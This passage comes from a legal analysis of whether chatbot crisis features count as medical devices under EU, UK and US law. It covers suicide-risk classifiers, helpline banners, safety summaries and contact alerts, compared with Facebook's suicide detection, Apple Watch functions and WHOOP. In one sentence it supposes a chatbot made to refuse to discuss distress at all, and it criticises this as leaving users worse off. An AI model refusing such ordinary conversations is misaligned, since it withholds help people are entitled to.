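Once a company has ruled out accessories and software that controls other devices, three conditions remain. The software must do more than store, send or look up information; it must act for the benefit of individual patients; and it must have a medical purpose. The banner's classifier and the contact alert meet the first two, since both analyse one person's words to help that person. Safety summaries mostly meet them too, but it is harder to decide whether any of these features has a medical purpose.

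According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, the danger of a failure affects only the risk class of a device, not whether software is a device in the first place. Crisis features therefore do not qualify as devices just because lives depend on them.

A May 2025 draft of the revised guidance gives the example of software that adds dementia detection to an ordinary voice recorder. A suicide classifier added to a chatbot looks fairly similar. But dementia is clearly a disease, and the maker of the voice recorder software openly intends to detect it.

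### The court rulings behind the test

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has twice set out how much the manufacturer's purpose matters, and in July 2026 it added a condition.

The first case, Brain Products (C-219/11), was about ActiveTwo, a machine that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Its Dutch maker, BioSemi, sold it for research into cognition and stated on its website that it was not designed for medical uses. A competitor sued, arguing that ActiveTwo needed certification as a medical device whatever BioSemi intended. According to Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole*, the competitor lost twice, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then referred the question to the CJEU. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012) explains that in November 2012 the CJEU held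 that a product which otherwise fits the definition of a medical device is outside the rules if its manufacturer does not intend a medical purpose.

The court's Advocate General had suggested a limit in a non-binding opinion. William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices* reports the Advocate General's view that a product which by its very nature serves only medical purposes is a device even if its maker doesn't describe it as one. ChatGPT obviously has non-medical uses. Trusted Contact has only one use, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it is medical.

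In Snitem (C-329/16), the CJEU applied the test to software. France had required national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem, a trade association, and Philips France objected that some of this software was already a medical device with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. The *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) held that software is a device if it compares a patient's own data with the drugs a doctor is considering and detects interactions or excessive doses, even if it doesn't act on the body. Software that only archives, collects or transmits data is not a device, and general-purpose software doesn't become one merely because a hospital uses it.

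The CJEU also assessed the software function by function. If a program has medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones need the CE mark, and the manufacturer has to identify the boundaries between them. So if Trusted Contact were a device, the rest of ChatGPT would not be regulated as one, as in the United States. Once a function has the mark, a member state can't demand a second certificate for it. Device status might therefore hinder a country that wanted its own approval scheme for suicide detectors.

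The new condition comes from Diagramm Halbach (C-427/24), a dispute about blank hospital wristbands that the manufacturer had advertised with statistics on medication errors. According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), the court requires that the manufacturer's description of how the product is used show a medical purpose, and that the product objectively be able to serve that purpose. The wristbands met neither requirement. They identified patients, which a name badge could do equally well, and the statistics were just background to help sell them.

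The ruling helps the companies by making OpenAI's stated interest in protecting users' "life, health, and safety" look more like background than a description of use. But a company that says its software searches chats for signs of suicide risk and alerts a parent is describing how people will use the product. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* advises companies to assess AI tools one feature at a time, and lists calculating risks and predicting deterioration among the functions more likely to make software a device.

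Osborne Clarke adds that a maker cannot take a device out of the MDR by deleting medical language. This is consistent with the first requirement, that a product have a stated medical purpose, if the court looks at the use described and ignores the vocabulary. Renaming suicide risk a "serious safety concern" would then change little, because the company still has to tell users and parents what the alert is for.

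### Why a detector would land in a high class

The MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers can certify most Class I products themselves. From Class IIa upwards, they need independent approval from a notified body, a private certifier designated by a national authority.

Rule 11 puts software in Class IIa if people use its information to make diagnostic or treatment decisions. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes falls under a separate provision, and all other software is in Class I. The Medical Device Coordination Group considers the wording on decisions broad enough to describe medical software generally, so a suicide-risk detector that qualified as a device would be unlikely to be in Class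 I.

If a classifier misses a person who is planning suicide, no reviewer sees the conversation and the chosen friend gets no alert, which the friend may take as a good sign. If the person then dies, the missing alert may have contributed. A false alarm can also do harm, but it is less likely to be fatal.

Rule 11 classifies software by what a decision based on wrong information could lead to. The Medical Device Coordination Group puts software that looks for melanoma in Class III, even though a missed melanoma was there before the scan. A company would therefore have a poor argument if it said that a missed crisis leaves nobody worse off because the friend would have heard nothing without the feature either.

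The exact class is harder to settle. An illustrative table in the guidance sets the class by the urgency of the patient's situation and the importance of the software's output. In a critical situation, software that diagnoses or treats belongs in Class III, software that drives clinical management in IIb, and software that informs it in IIa. Software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms is in IIb, because depression counts as serious rather than critical. Acute suicide risk is surely critical, which would put a similar diagnostic tool in III. OpenAI could argue that its classifier only selects cases for human reviewers and so belongs one class lower.

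*AI Companions for Mental Health* (Gennari and Palmieri, 2026) would put a companion chatbot in Class III whenever death cannot be excluded. That is too broad, because death can hardly ever be excluded in a conversation with a distressed person. The May 2025 draft guidance has a better standard, which requires that the harm be reasonably likely to follow from a decision based on wrong information. Under that standard, Class IIb or III is the best estimate for a contact alert that qualifies as a device.

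Rule 22 could also put safety summaries in Class III. It covers therapeutic devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the patient is managed. Under the guidance, software that adapts depression therapy to its own diagnostic results is in Class III, but it is in Class IIa if a specialist chooses the therapy. A safety summary also changes ChatGPT's answers without a clinician's involvement. Rule 22 would apply only if those answers counted as therapy, and OpenAI doesn't present them that way.

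A notified body would audit the company's quality management and examine its technical documents and clinical evaluation. It would expect evidence on how often a detector misses cases or raises false alarms among the people who will use it, and on whether the alert leads to the promised benefit. The notified body examines the documents for every Class III device but can sample those for Classes IIa and IIb. Makers of Class III devices must send it a safety report every year.

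The review might extend beyond the detector. Under the draft guidance, if a medical module depends on a non-medical product's interface, the module's maker must assess that interface too. Trusted Contact warns users in the chat before it alerts anyone, so the evidence under review could include ChatGPT's ordinary chat window.

### The pending reform and the AI Act

Rule 11 may soon change. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which would simplify the MDR and amend the list of product laws attached to the AI Act. Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the proposal would relax classification for certain devices and end fixed five-year recertification.

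The proposal would rewrite Rule 11 so that more low-risk software could stay in Class I, while keeping stricter classes for software used when a patient could die or deteriorate seriously. A mood diary might therefore stay in Class I, but a suicide-risk detector would probably still need assessment by a notified body.

The European Parliament's health committee published its draft report on 1 July 2026, according to MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly July 2026* (2026). Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the committee later adopted a position. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on a text before Rule 11 can change.

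Device status would also bring duties under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. AI that is itself a medical device is high-risk under the Act if the MDR requires a third party to assess it. Hauglid and Mahler (2023) explained this link in *Doctor Chatbot* while the Act was still a draft, and the final version kept it. Software under Rule 11 needs third-party assessment if it is in Class IIa or above.

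Under the AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records, allow human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure. Much of this overlaps with the MDR, and the Act lets manufacturers combine the paperwork. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so companies should check the current consolidated text before relying on the earlier date.

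The proposal to reform the MDR could matter more than the delay. It would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. This seems unlikely to leave manufacturers with two overlapping procedures, because Article 2(2) of the Act exempts Section B products from most of its direct requirements, though Gennari and Palmieri do expect an overlap. The Commission could later write similar requirements into device law.

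The AI Act still applies to a chatbot even if its crisis features are not medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and those whose models pose a systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

### Judging the product by what it does

Gennari and Palmieri think EU law gives too much weight to the manufacturer's description of its product. Their article in the *BioLaw Journal* is about AI companions, and they include general-purpose chatbots that people come to treat that way. A company can avoid clinical testing by calling its product a tool for reflection, even if people use it in place of a therapist they can't get an appointment with, and those users carry the risk.

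They would keep intended purpose as part of the test but add five indicators of a health function:

- the system gives tailored guidance to people in distress;
- it holds long conversations that resemble counselling;
- it adapts to earlier conversations or to the person's apparent state of mind;
- people can be expected to rely on it instead of, or alongside, professional care;
- minors or other vulnerable people use it or are likely to.

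A combination of the indicators, not necessarily all of them, would create a presumption that health regulators should look at the product. Gennari and Palmieri hope a national court will refer an ambiguous case to the CJEU, which could then adopt this reading without a change in the law.

The present test depends on a product's declared purpose, so it rewards careful wording. A person in crisis is unlikely to consult a help page to find out what a company intended, and two products that behave identically shouldn't need different evidence because their makers describe them differently. EU consumer law already takes account of how a product affects people, whatever its declared purpose.

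Gennari and Palmieri's five indicators are very broad, however. ChatGPT has all five today, and so would any capable chatbot that remembers past conversations and answers a sad teenager with some care. They say they don't want every AI companion to be classified as a medical device, but they set no threshold that would separate ChatGPT from chatbots that should be. A company could reduce its exposure to regulation by making its chatbot refuse to discuss distress at all, which might well leave users worse off.

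The indicators also fit crisis features unevenly. They describe the trained reply well, since it is a tailored conversation with someone in distress, but hardly describe a contact alert, which holds no conversation. Yet the alert comes closest to monitoring or prediction under the MDR. A functional test for these features would have to cover whether the software assesses an individual's risk and what happens as a result.

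Gennari and Palmieri accept that relying on intended purpose has the advantage of legal certainty, and the lack of it is a serious difficulty for their own proposal. Manufacturers need to know whether a product is a device before they sell it, but users come to rely on it only afterwards. A notified body also needs a stated purpose to test against, such as detecting suicide risk in adults who write in German, because it can't sensibly examine whether a chatbot is safe for everything that lonely people may use it for.

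Diagramm Halbach supports their argument less than it might seem to. The judges treated objective function as a second requirement and used it to keep a product out of the MDR. A court that wanted to replace the manufacturer's purpose with foreseeable use would have to reconcile that with the words "intended by the manufacturer" in Article 2(1) and with its own judgments in Brain Products and Snitem.

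### The UK position

The question is already a practical one in the UK, one of the first four countries Meta chose for its parent alerts. None of the four is in the EU, and Facebook had earlier excluded EU users from its suicide detection.

Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on the directive that the CJEU interpreted in Brain Products and Snitem. Both judgments are still relevant in British courts because they predate the end of the Brexit transition in 2020, but Diagramm Halbach is not binding there. The Regulations' definition of a medical device includes diagnosing, preventing, monitoring and treating disease, but not prediction or prognosis. The MDR applies in Northern Ireland, so the UK has two systems.

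The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, published guidance on digital mental health technology in 2025. Under the guidance, developers should consider both what a product is for and how much the software does. An app that displays fixed information about depression is unlikely to be a device. Software that analyses a person's answers to diagnose or treat a mental health condition probably is one. A helpline list is close to the first example. A classifier that reads private conversations for signs of suicide risk does far more than display information, although its maker can still dispute that its purpose is medical.

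In a March 2023 blog post, the MHRA said that a general-purpose large language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no claim that people can use it for a medical purpose. A model that a developer builds, adapts or directs towards medical purposes probably is one. This position helps protect ChatGPT as a whole from being classed as a medical device, but it protects Trusted Contact less, because OpenAI built that feature for one situation and directs it at people who may be suicidal.

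Great Britain also assigns risk classes differently from the EU. When the MHRA issued its mental health guidance, Great Britain still classified software under the old directive's rules, which have no equivalent of Rule 11 and leave much software in Class I. Under those rules, the maker of a suicide-risk detector might have been able to certify it without outside review, while the same product would need review by a notified body in France. The government was planning at the time to move more software into higher classes.

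### The four functions in Europe

These verdicts assume that companies continue to describe the features as they do now.

| Function | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reply | Probably not a device: it belongs to general-purpose software with no stated medical purpose. | Probably not, in line with the MHRA's position on general-purpose models |
| Helpline banner | Probably not. The contacts are only information, but the classifier leaves some doubt. | Probably not |
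| Safety summary | Probably not, though it tracks one person's risk over time. Low confidence. | Probably not. Low confidence. |
| Contact alert | Slightly more likely a device than not, and then in Class IIb or III. Low confidence. | Close to even, because the definition omits prediction; possibly in a lower class |

The conclusions are much the same as in the United States, but a mistake would have more serious consequences for a company in the EU. The MDR has no equivalent of the FDA's enforcement-discretion examples, some of which resemble the banner that shows people a helpline number. If a court decided that the banner's classifier had a medical purpose, Anthropic would probably need a notified body to assess the feature.

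Vague descriptions may protect a company better in the EU than in the United States, where the FDA can also look at design. Under Diagramm Halbach, a product with an objective medical function is not a medical device unless the manufacturer's own account of its use includes a medical purpose. Vague descriptions help more with features that run in the background, such as safety summaries, than with contact alerts, because people have to learn what the alerts will be about before they can agree to be trusted contacts.

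European companies also have less control over when the question reaches a court. In the United States, the federal government enforces the device statute, and a company's rivals cannot sue under it. In Europe, Brain Products began with a competitor's lawsuit, and Diagramm Halbach began when a German trade association accused a distributor of unfair competition. A start-up that had paid to certify its own suicide-risk detector would have an obvious reason to bring the next case.

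## Checking the answer against earlier consumer products

The verdicts so far rest on definitions, guidance and court rulings. No device regulator has published a decision on a crisis feature in a general-purpose chatbot, so the next best evidence is how regulators treated earlier consumer products that monitored ordinary people for signs of danger. These products include Facebook's scanning of posts for suicide risk, which began in 2017, the fall detection and irregular heart rhythm checks that Apple added to its watch in 2018, and a blood pressure feature that the wristband maker WHOOP disputed with the FDA for about a year.

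### How to use a precedent

An earlier product is a useful guide only if it resembles the crisis feature in ways that matter to a device regulator. Four comparisons do most of the work:

- the product's purpose, such as finding a disease, responding to an accident or encouraging fitness;
- the maker's claims about it;
- who acts on the output, which might be the user, a doctor, a friend or the police;
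- the harm that follows if the output is wrong.

An earlier product can resemble a chatbot's crisis feature in one respect and differ in another. Apple's fall detection and OpenAI's Trusted Contact both message someone the user chose beforehand, but Apple's software responds to a hard impact, while OpenAI's responds to an inference about a person's state of mind.

Some regulatory decisions are also stronger evidence than others. De Novo is the FDA's route for low- or moderate-risk devices with no earlier equivalent. When the agency grants a De Novo request, it creates a classification that also applies to later products of the same type. A warning letter only sets out the agency's view that a company has broken the law, and a court may disagree. Inaction is the weakest evidence, because the FDA may have thought the product was not a device, chosen not to enforce the rules, or never looked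 into it.

### Facebook's suicide detection

Facebook's software scored posts between 0 and 1 for the risk of imminent harm, using the post and worried comments from friends, such as "Are you ok?" Staff reviewed the posts it flagged. If they thought a case was urgent, the company asked local authorities to intervene, according to New Atlas' *Facebook's suicide prevention algorithm raises ethical concerns*. Facebook also contacted users who seemed to be at risk and suggested ways to find help.

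The company reported that it had asked local authorities for a welfare check in about 3,500 cases in roughly the first year. The London Economic noted that little was known about the outcomes of those requests or the credentials of the staff who reviewed the posts. Without the outcomes, nobody outside the company could tell how many of the 3,500 people were in danger or how many the police reached in time.

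The reporter Natasha Singer described a case, summarised in Advisory Board (2019), in which police found a woman after Facebook had flagged her post. They made her go to a hospital for screening, although she said she wasn't having suicidal thoughts. One case can't show how often this happened, but it does show that a false alarm could lead to a forced hospital visit.

By late 2018 Facebook was using the system in many countries but not in Europe, which New Atlas links to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Under the regulation, which had applied since May, companies can process health information only on narrow grounds such as explicit consent, and Facebook scanned posts without asking each user for that consent. So privacy law kept the system away from EU users before any European regulator had to decide whether it was a medical device.

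The best-known criticism came in February 2019 from Ian Barnett, a biostatistician at the University of Pennsylvania, and John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston. Their paper, *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation*, treated the system as a health intervention that nobody had properly tested. CBS News reported that they wanted Facebook to meet the standards of clinical research, including outside expert review and informed consent from the people whose data it used. Facebook did not describe the programme as research. Torous had already told Singer that the programme was "black box medicine", because outsiders couldn't tell what the software was picking up or whether the response suited the risk.

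Writing for the Petrie-Flom Center (2018), the health law scholar Mason Marks explained how the system could avoid so much oversight. He separated suicide prediction by hospitals from what he called "social suicide prediction" by internet platforms. US health privacy law, medical ethics and the rules on human research generally apply to a hospital that predicts suicide from patient records, but generally not to a platform that predicts it from posts.

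Marks later concluded in *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that the system's risks were high, its benefits were unclear and Facebook should do less of this monitoring. He worried most about the police, who might search a home without a warrant, get into a violent confrontation or make the person's mental health worse. These dangers are serious, but the lack of outcome data weakens his conclusion about as much as it weakens Facebook's claims of success. If most of the 3,500 checks reached someone in real danger, doing less would have been a mistake.

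In *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, Toomey called the case for regulating Facebook's suicide prevention algorithm like medicine "misguided and alarmist". He is right that people can die if a useful system is held back until the evidence is perfect. But Facebook could have kept the system running while it published what happened after its calls or let independent researchers study them.

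There is no public record of the FDA or any other device regulator classifying the system, ordering Facebook (now Meta) to seek approval or taking any other action over it. The practice has since grown. Meta made at least 19,000 referrals in the year before July 2026, over five times the early figure, though the two totals may not cover the same things.

Facebook's experience suggests that the FDA is not eager to regulate suicide detection by technology companies. It is much weaker evidence about what the law requires, since the agency never explained its silence. Trusted Contact also differs from Facebook's system in ways that help OpenAI. The user chooses the contact, is notified first, and faces a friend rather than a police officer. Meta's plan to contact emergency services about Meta AI users is much closer to Facebook's system.

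### Apple's heart functions

Apple took the opposite course and asked the FDA to classify its heart functions. In September 2018 the agency granted two De Novo requests, both for software that checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The ECG app gives a result after the wearer touches the watch's crown for 30 seconds, while the irregular-rhythm notification feature runs in the background.

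Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature* reproduces the FDA's summary of how the notification works. The wearer must first turn the feature on. From time to time, when the wearer is still, the watch records the gaps between heartbeats for a minute, and the software labels the recording irregular or not. If five of six consecutive recordings within 48 hours are irregular, the wearer gets a notification and a suggestion to seek medical care.

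Apple's program works quite similarly to a classifier that triggers a helpline banner. Both monitor people who mostly have nothing wrong with them, check without being asked, and point the user towards help. However, Apple's program looks for a named heart disorder and tells the wearer about it, while Claude's banner offers a helpline without telling users that they may be ill.

The FDA classified Apple's software as a device despite the company's disclaimers. According to its indications for use, the feature does not replace traditional diagnosis, and the FDA describes the product type as "not intended to provide a diagnosis". Apple had asked for the classification, so the agency never had to overcome an objection. But the order still makes it harder for a chatbot company to argue that a classifier can't be a device merely because it screens people and leaves diagnosis to someone else.

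The FDA's list of risks for Apple's irregular rhythm software would need few changes for a crisis feature. The software might miss an irregular rhythm and delay treatment, or raise a false alarm that leads to unnecessary procedures. A wearer might also trust the watch too much and ignore symptoms because it had sent no notification. To reduce these risks, the agency set special controls, which are requirements for one type of device. Makers must test the detector in people under realistic conditions, check the software, show that ordinary users understand the output, and summarize the clinical results in the labelling.

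Apple's labelling warns that getting no notification does not mean the user is healthy. In a usability study, 36 of 37 people indicated that the absence of a notification would not affect their medical decisions. Nobody has published a similar test of whether trusted contacts assume there is no crisis when they receive no message.

The FDA granted Apple's request for the notification even though the detector was imperfect. In a sub-study that Apple submitted, 226 people who had already received one notification gave usable data while wearing an ECG patch, which records the heart's electrical activity. The main measure was positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct. PPV was 66.6% for single irregular recordings, below the target that Apple had set in advance, and 78.9% for complete notifications, although only 57 people received one during the test. The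 FDA accepted the wider evidence as support for the feature.

The ECG app had stronger results. The summary of that decision, also reproduced by Innolitics, describes a study of 602 people at five sites. Among recordings that both the app and the cardiologists could classify, the app correctly flagged 98.3% of those with atrial fibrillation (its sensitivity) and correctly left 99.6% of those with normal rhythms unflagged (its specificity). But about half the participants had atrial fibrillation when they joined, so the study did not test the app among mostly healthy buyers.

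Apple has repeatedly sought FDA clearance for functions of this kind. In June 2022 the FDA cleared Apple's AFib History feature through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that a product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. It cleared a sleep apnoea notification in September 2024 and, as Fierce Biotech reported, notifications of possible hypertension a year later. Each of these functions is designed to detect or track a recognised medical condition. A chatbot company could reasonably argue that a feature that only offers support is different, but would have more trouble making that argument for one that tracks a person's suicide risk.

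### The Apple Heart Study

Apple also paid for a much larger study of its notification. For *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019) recruited 419,297 people in eight months without asking any to visit a clinic. The participants used their own phones and watches, and all reported never having had atrial fibrillation. Anyone who received a notification could speak to a doctor by video, and the researchers then mailed them an ECG patch to wear for up to a week.

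Over a median of 117 days, the watch notified 2,161 participants, or 0.52%. The rate depended heavily on age. The *2021 ISHNE/ HRS/ EHRA/ APHRS collaborative statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (2021) reports a rate of 3.2% among participants aged 65 or over.

Of the 2,161 people, 450 (about one in five) returned a patch with usable data. The patch found atrial fibrillation in 34% of them. The other notifications were not necessarily wrong, because the rhythm can come and go and people put the patch on an average of 13 days after the notification. For a fairer test of the software, the researchers looked at people whose watch produced another notification while they were wearing the patch. The patch showed atrial fibrillation at the same moment in 84% of those cases.

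Both percentages are correct, but a company could mislead people by quoting only the better one. The 84% measures how often the software read the pulse correctly at that moment. The 34% is closer to what a doctor would find when examining notified patients two weeks later. A suicide classifier could have the same gap, since it might correctly recognise despair in a message that the writer no longer meant by the time a friend called.

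People who received no notification did not get a patch, so the study could not show how many cases the watch had missed. It also had no comparison group, and it was designed to measure the detector's performance rather than to find out whether notifications prevented strokes. Perez and colleagues found that 57% of the 1,376 notified participants who answered a survey after 90 days had contacted a health care provider outside the study. There were no reports of serious harm from the app.

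A detector's notification rate also depends on its maker's choices. *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches* compares Apple's study with one of similar size by Fitbit. Fitbit required at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm before notifying anyone, a stricter rule than Apple's, but its watch monitored people more continuously. Fitbit notified about 1% of participants, roughly twice Apple's rate, although the two groups also differed in age and sex.

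OpenAI and Meta could copy some of what Apple did. Apple showed that a consumer company can recruit hundreds of thousands of users, get their consent in an app and publish how often its detector is right. The ECG patch would be harder to copy, because no sensor can confirm that someone was suicidal at a given moment. In a comparable study, clinicians would need to speak to flagged users soon after the flag, and to some unflagged users.

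### Fall detection and seizure detection

Apple launched fall detection in the same month as the FDA's two heart decisions. According to Healthcare Packaging, the watch's motion sensors detect a fall, and the wearer gets an alert with the option to call for help. If the wearer doesn't move for more than a minute, the watch calls emergency services automatically and sends the wearer's location to chosen contacts.

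Some reports at the time, including that one, wrongly gave the impression that the FDA had put the whole watch in Class II, its middle risk class. Mulero (2018), in *Apple Sets the Stage for FDA Regulation on Two Types of AFib*, explains that the agency granted two requests, both for heart apps. Neither order covers fall detection, and there is no public record of a separate clearance for it or of an FDA decision that it is not a device.

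The FDA's published examples of enforcement discretion include apps that let a user start an emergency call. Fall detection fits this description only until the wearer stops responding. After that, the watch calls automatically, much as OpenAI, rather than the user, decides whether to send a Trusted Contact message. So the FDA has apparently tolerated automatic calls for help for eight years without explaining why.

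Apple can also argue that a fall is an accident, not a disease. A healthy person may slip on ice, and a bystander would call for help without making a medical judgement.

That argument does not work for seizures. The American Hospital Association's *The FDA Clears Apple Watch-Powered Platform for Seizure Monitoring* (2025) describes EpiWatch, an FDA-cleared app that monitors Apple Watch wearers for tonic-clonic seizures, which cause convulsions and loss of consciousness. The same watch may also detect falls, but an app that monitors for seizures plainly has a medical purpose.

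Contact alerts are somewhere between the two. A suicidal crisis is an emergency that a friend might recognise without training, like a fall, and it can happen to someone with no diagnosed illness. But it is also something that psychiatrists routinely assess and treat, like a seizure disorder.

The FDA also lists software that it does regulate, including software that analyses a patient's medical information for a life-threatening or urgent condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a health care professional. A contact alert is just as urgent, but a late-night chat is not obviously medical information, and the person alerted is usually a layperson. The list also covers software that gives patients or caregivers a diagnosis or treatment recommendation for a particular person, but a request to check on a friend is hardly a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation.

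### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

The WHOOP dispute is the clearest recent example of the FDA regulating a consumer feature over its maker's objections. WHOOP sells a screenless wristband and an app that interprets its data. The Blood Pressure Insights feature estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow patterns during sleep. The wearer first calibrates it with an ordinary blood pressure cuff. WHOOP trained the feature's model on more than 32,000 nights of sleep from over 11,000 members.

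The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, told WHOOP that it was selling an unauthorised medical device. The agency reasoned that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a product that estimates it is intended for diagnosis. The FDA had already cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels never mentioned diagnosing hypertension, and it saw no reason to treat WHOOP differently.

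The FDA also cited WHOOP's wording and design. The company had advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights", and the app showed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge. WHOOP's disclaimers did not outweigh this, and the agency pointed to evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. It also rejected the idea that the feature was low-risk, because a falsely low reading might reassure someone with hypertension, who might then delay treatment and later have a stroke.

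WHOOP refused to switch off its blood pressure feature, as Bloomberg Government's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August. In *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, the company called the feature a wellness tool that helped members see how blood pressure related to sleep, stress and exercise. It relied on Congress's exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, and pointed to its warnings to users. It also defended the feature's accuracy, which it said the FDA had not questioned.

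*Blood Pressure Rising*, a post by lawyers at FDA Law Blog, objected that the FDA had turned the law of intended use "on its head". It argued that a product's status had long depended on its maker's claims, but the FDA's letter to WHOOP relied almost entirely on what blood pressure can reveal. Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, added that the same logic would make bathroom scales medical devices, because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. She also thought WHOOP's phrase "medical-grade" was damaging, and noted that the company sold its blood pressure feature in its top subscription tier alongside functions that the FDA had cleared.

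The bathroom scales are a good objection to treating inherent association as a complete test, since almost any fact about the body can help a doctor diagnose something. The idea is more convincing when a product's output has no obvious nonmedical use. People can track their weight, and perhaps their blood pressure, out of an interest in fitness, but a suicide-risk flag has no obvious fitness use. The FDA's reasoning therefore seems to fit Trusted Contact better than WHOOP.

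The blood pressure example doesn't settle whether crisis features are medical devices. The FDA could connect a blood pressure reading directly with hypertension because doctors define that disease by such readings. Suicidal thinking doesn't define any one illness in that way, so the agency would still have to treat suicide risk as a condition in its own right.

The FDA then changed its policy in its January 2026 wellness guidance, which allows some blood pressure estimates to count as wellness features. According to Healthcare Dive, WHOOP also changed its product, including the boundaries on its dial, so that users would not think it was classifying their blood pressure clinically. In its *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated 17 June, the FDA told WHOOP that it did not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified".

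WHOOP won the right to keep selling, but it did not get a ruling that the feature falls outside the device definition. The letter applies only to the modified feature. Under the wellness policy it cites, the FDA does not examine whether a low-risk product is a device. The FDA never formally withdrew its theory of inherent association, and no court has tested it in this dispute.

Duke University researchers warn in *When Does a Fitness Tracker Become a Medical Device?* that the new policy could create two tiers of products, with consumers getting medical-looking measurements that nobody has properly validated. They want wellness products to disclose when the FDA has not evaluated a measurement. OpenAI and Meta could add a similar notice to their alerts at almost no cost, whatever the alerts' legal status.

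A chatbot company is unlikely to avoid device regulation the way WHOOP did. The FDA could accommodate blood pressure tracking because it already had a policy for wellness products and people have non-medical reasons to follow their readings. Suicide risk fits none of the wellness purposes that the agency recognises. The FDA would need a different policy, perhaps one written for emergency alerts, before it could give a company like OpenAI a similar letter.

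### The closest precedent for each function

These products mostly support the earlier verdicts but change how certain two of them are. Apple's irregular-rhythm notification makes the helpline banner look a little more like a device, because it shows that background screening can count as a device function even if it only encourages the user to seek care. The precedents for contact alerts conflict. EpiWatch and the FDA's warning letter to WHOOP suggest that such alerts are devices, but Facebook's system and fall detection have both operated for years without any known device review. A contact alert is still slightly more likely than not to be a device, but the FDA seems unlikely to act unless an alert goes badly wrong or a company makes medical claims.

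| Function | Closest precedent | Where the likeness holds | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reply | WHOOP's blood pressure feature, though only loosely | A general consumer product touches on health, and its maker's claims affect its status. | WHOOP measures something about the body in a separate feature. The reply is a conversation and is hard to separate from the chatbot. |
| Helpline banner | Apple's irregular-rhythm notification | Software screens mostly healthy people in the background and points the user to help. | Apple's notification names a suspected heart disorder. The banner names no illness, and a false alarm usually costs only a click. |
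| Safety summary | Apple's AFib History | Software keeps a record of a person's risk or condition over time. | Apple's wearers can read their record and show it to a doctor. Only ChatGPT uses the safety summary. |
| Contact alert | Facebook's system for the subject matter; Apple's fall detection for the way the alert works | Facebook also combined a classifier with human review. Apple also messages contacts whom the user chose in advance. | Facebook sent the authorities to people who had not signed up for it. A fall is a physical event, while suicide risk is an inference from private conversation. |

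## Setting the risk class, the route to market and the control of updates

If the FDA decided that contact alerts were medical devices, it would assign them to a risk class, which would largely determine what OpenAI and Meta had to submit. Updates might well cause more trouble than the first application, because the companies often replace the models behind their chatbots within months.

### Risk classes and routes to market

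US law sorts medical devices into three risk classes. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only general controls, which include registering with the FDA and labelling the product properly. Class II devices, such as Apple's heart functions, must also meet special controls written for their type. Class III devices, such as implanted pacemakers, are those that these controls can't make reasonably safe and effective, and that either sustain life, matter greatly for preventing harm to health, or pose an unreasonable risk.

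Most Class I devices can go on sale without review. Most Class II devices take the 510(k) route, which Apple used for AFib History. This route requires a new product to be substantially equivalent to an older one, meaning that it has the same intended use and that any new technology does not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through this route.

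Class III devices go through premarket approval. The maker can't rely on an older product and has to prove with its own evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

A new kind of device goes into Class III automatically, however harmless it is. To move it to Class I or II through the De Novo route, the maker has to show that the controls available in that class are enough. If the maker succeeds, later makers of similar products can use the 510(k) route.

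### Why De Novo is the likeliest route

A contact alert, in which a program searches private chats for suicide risk and messages a friend, has no obvious equivalent. The FDA has authorised apps that treat psychiatric conditions alongside ordinary care, and aids for diagnosing autism and assessing ADHD, but none has the same intended use. At the November 2025 advisory committee meeting, Jay Gupta of the FDA said that new kinds of mental health diagnostics may need De Novo review. The start-up Kintsugi was then preparing a De Novo request for software that analyses ordinary conversations for vocal signs of depression and anxiety, which is perhaps the most similar product to a suicide classifier.

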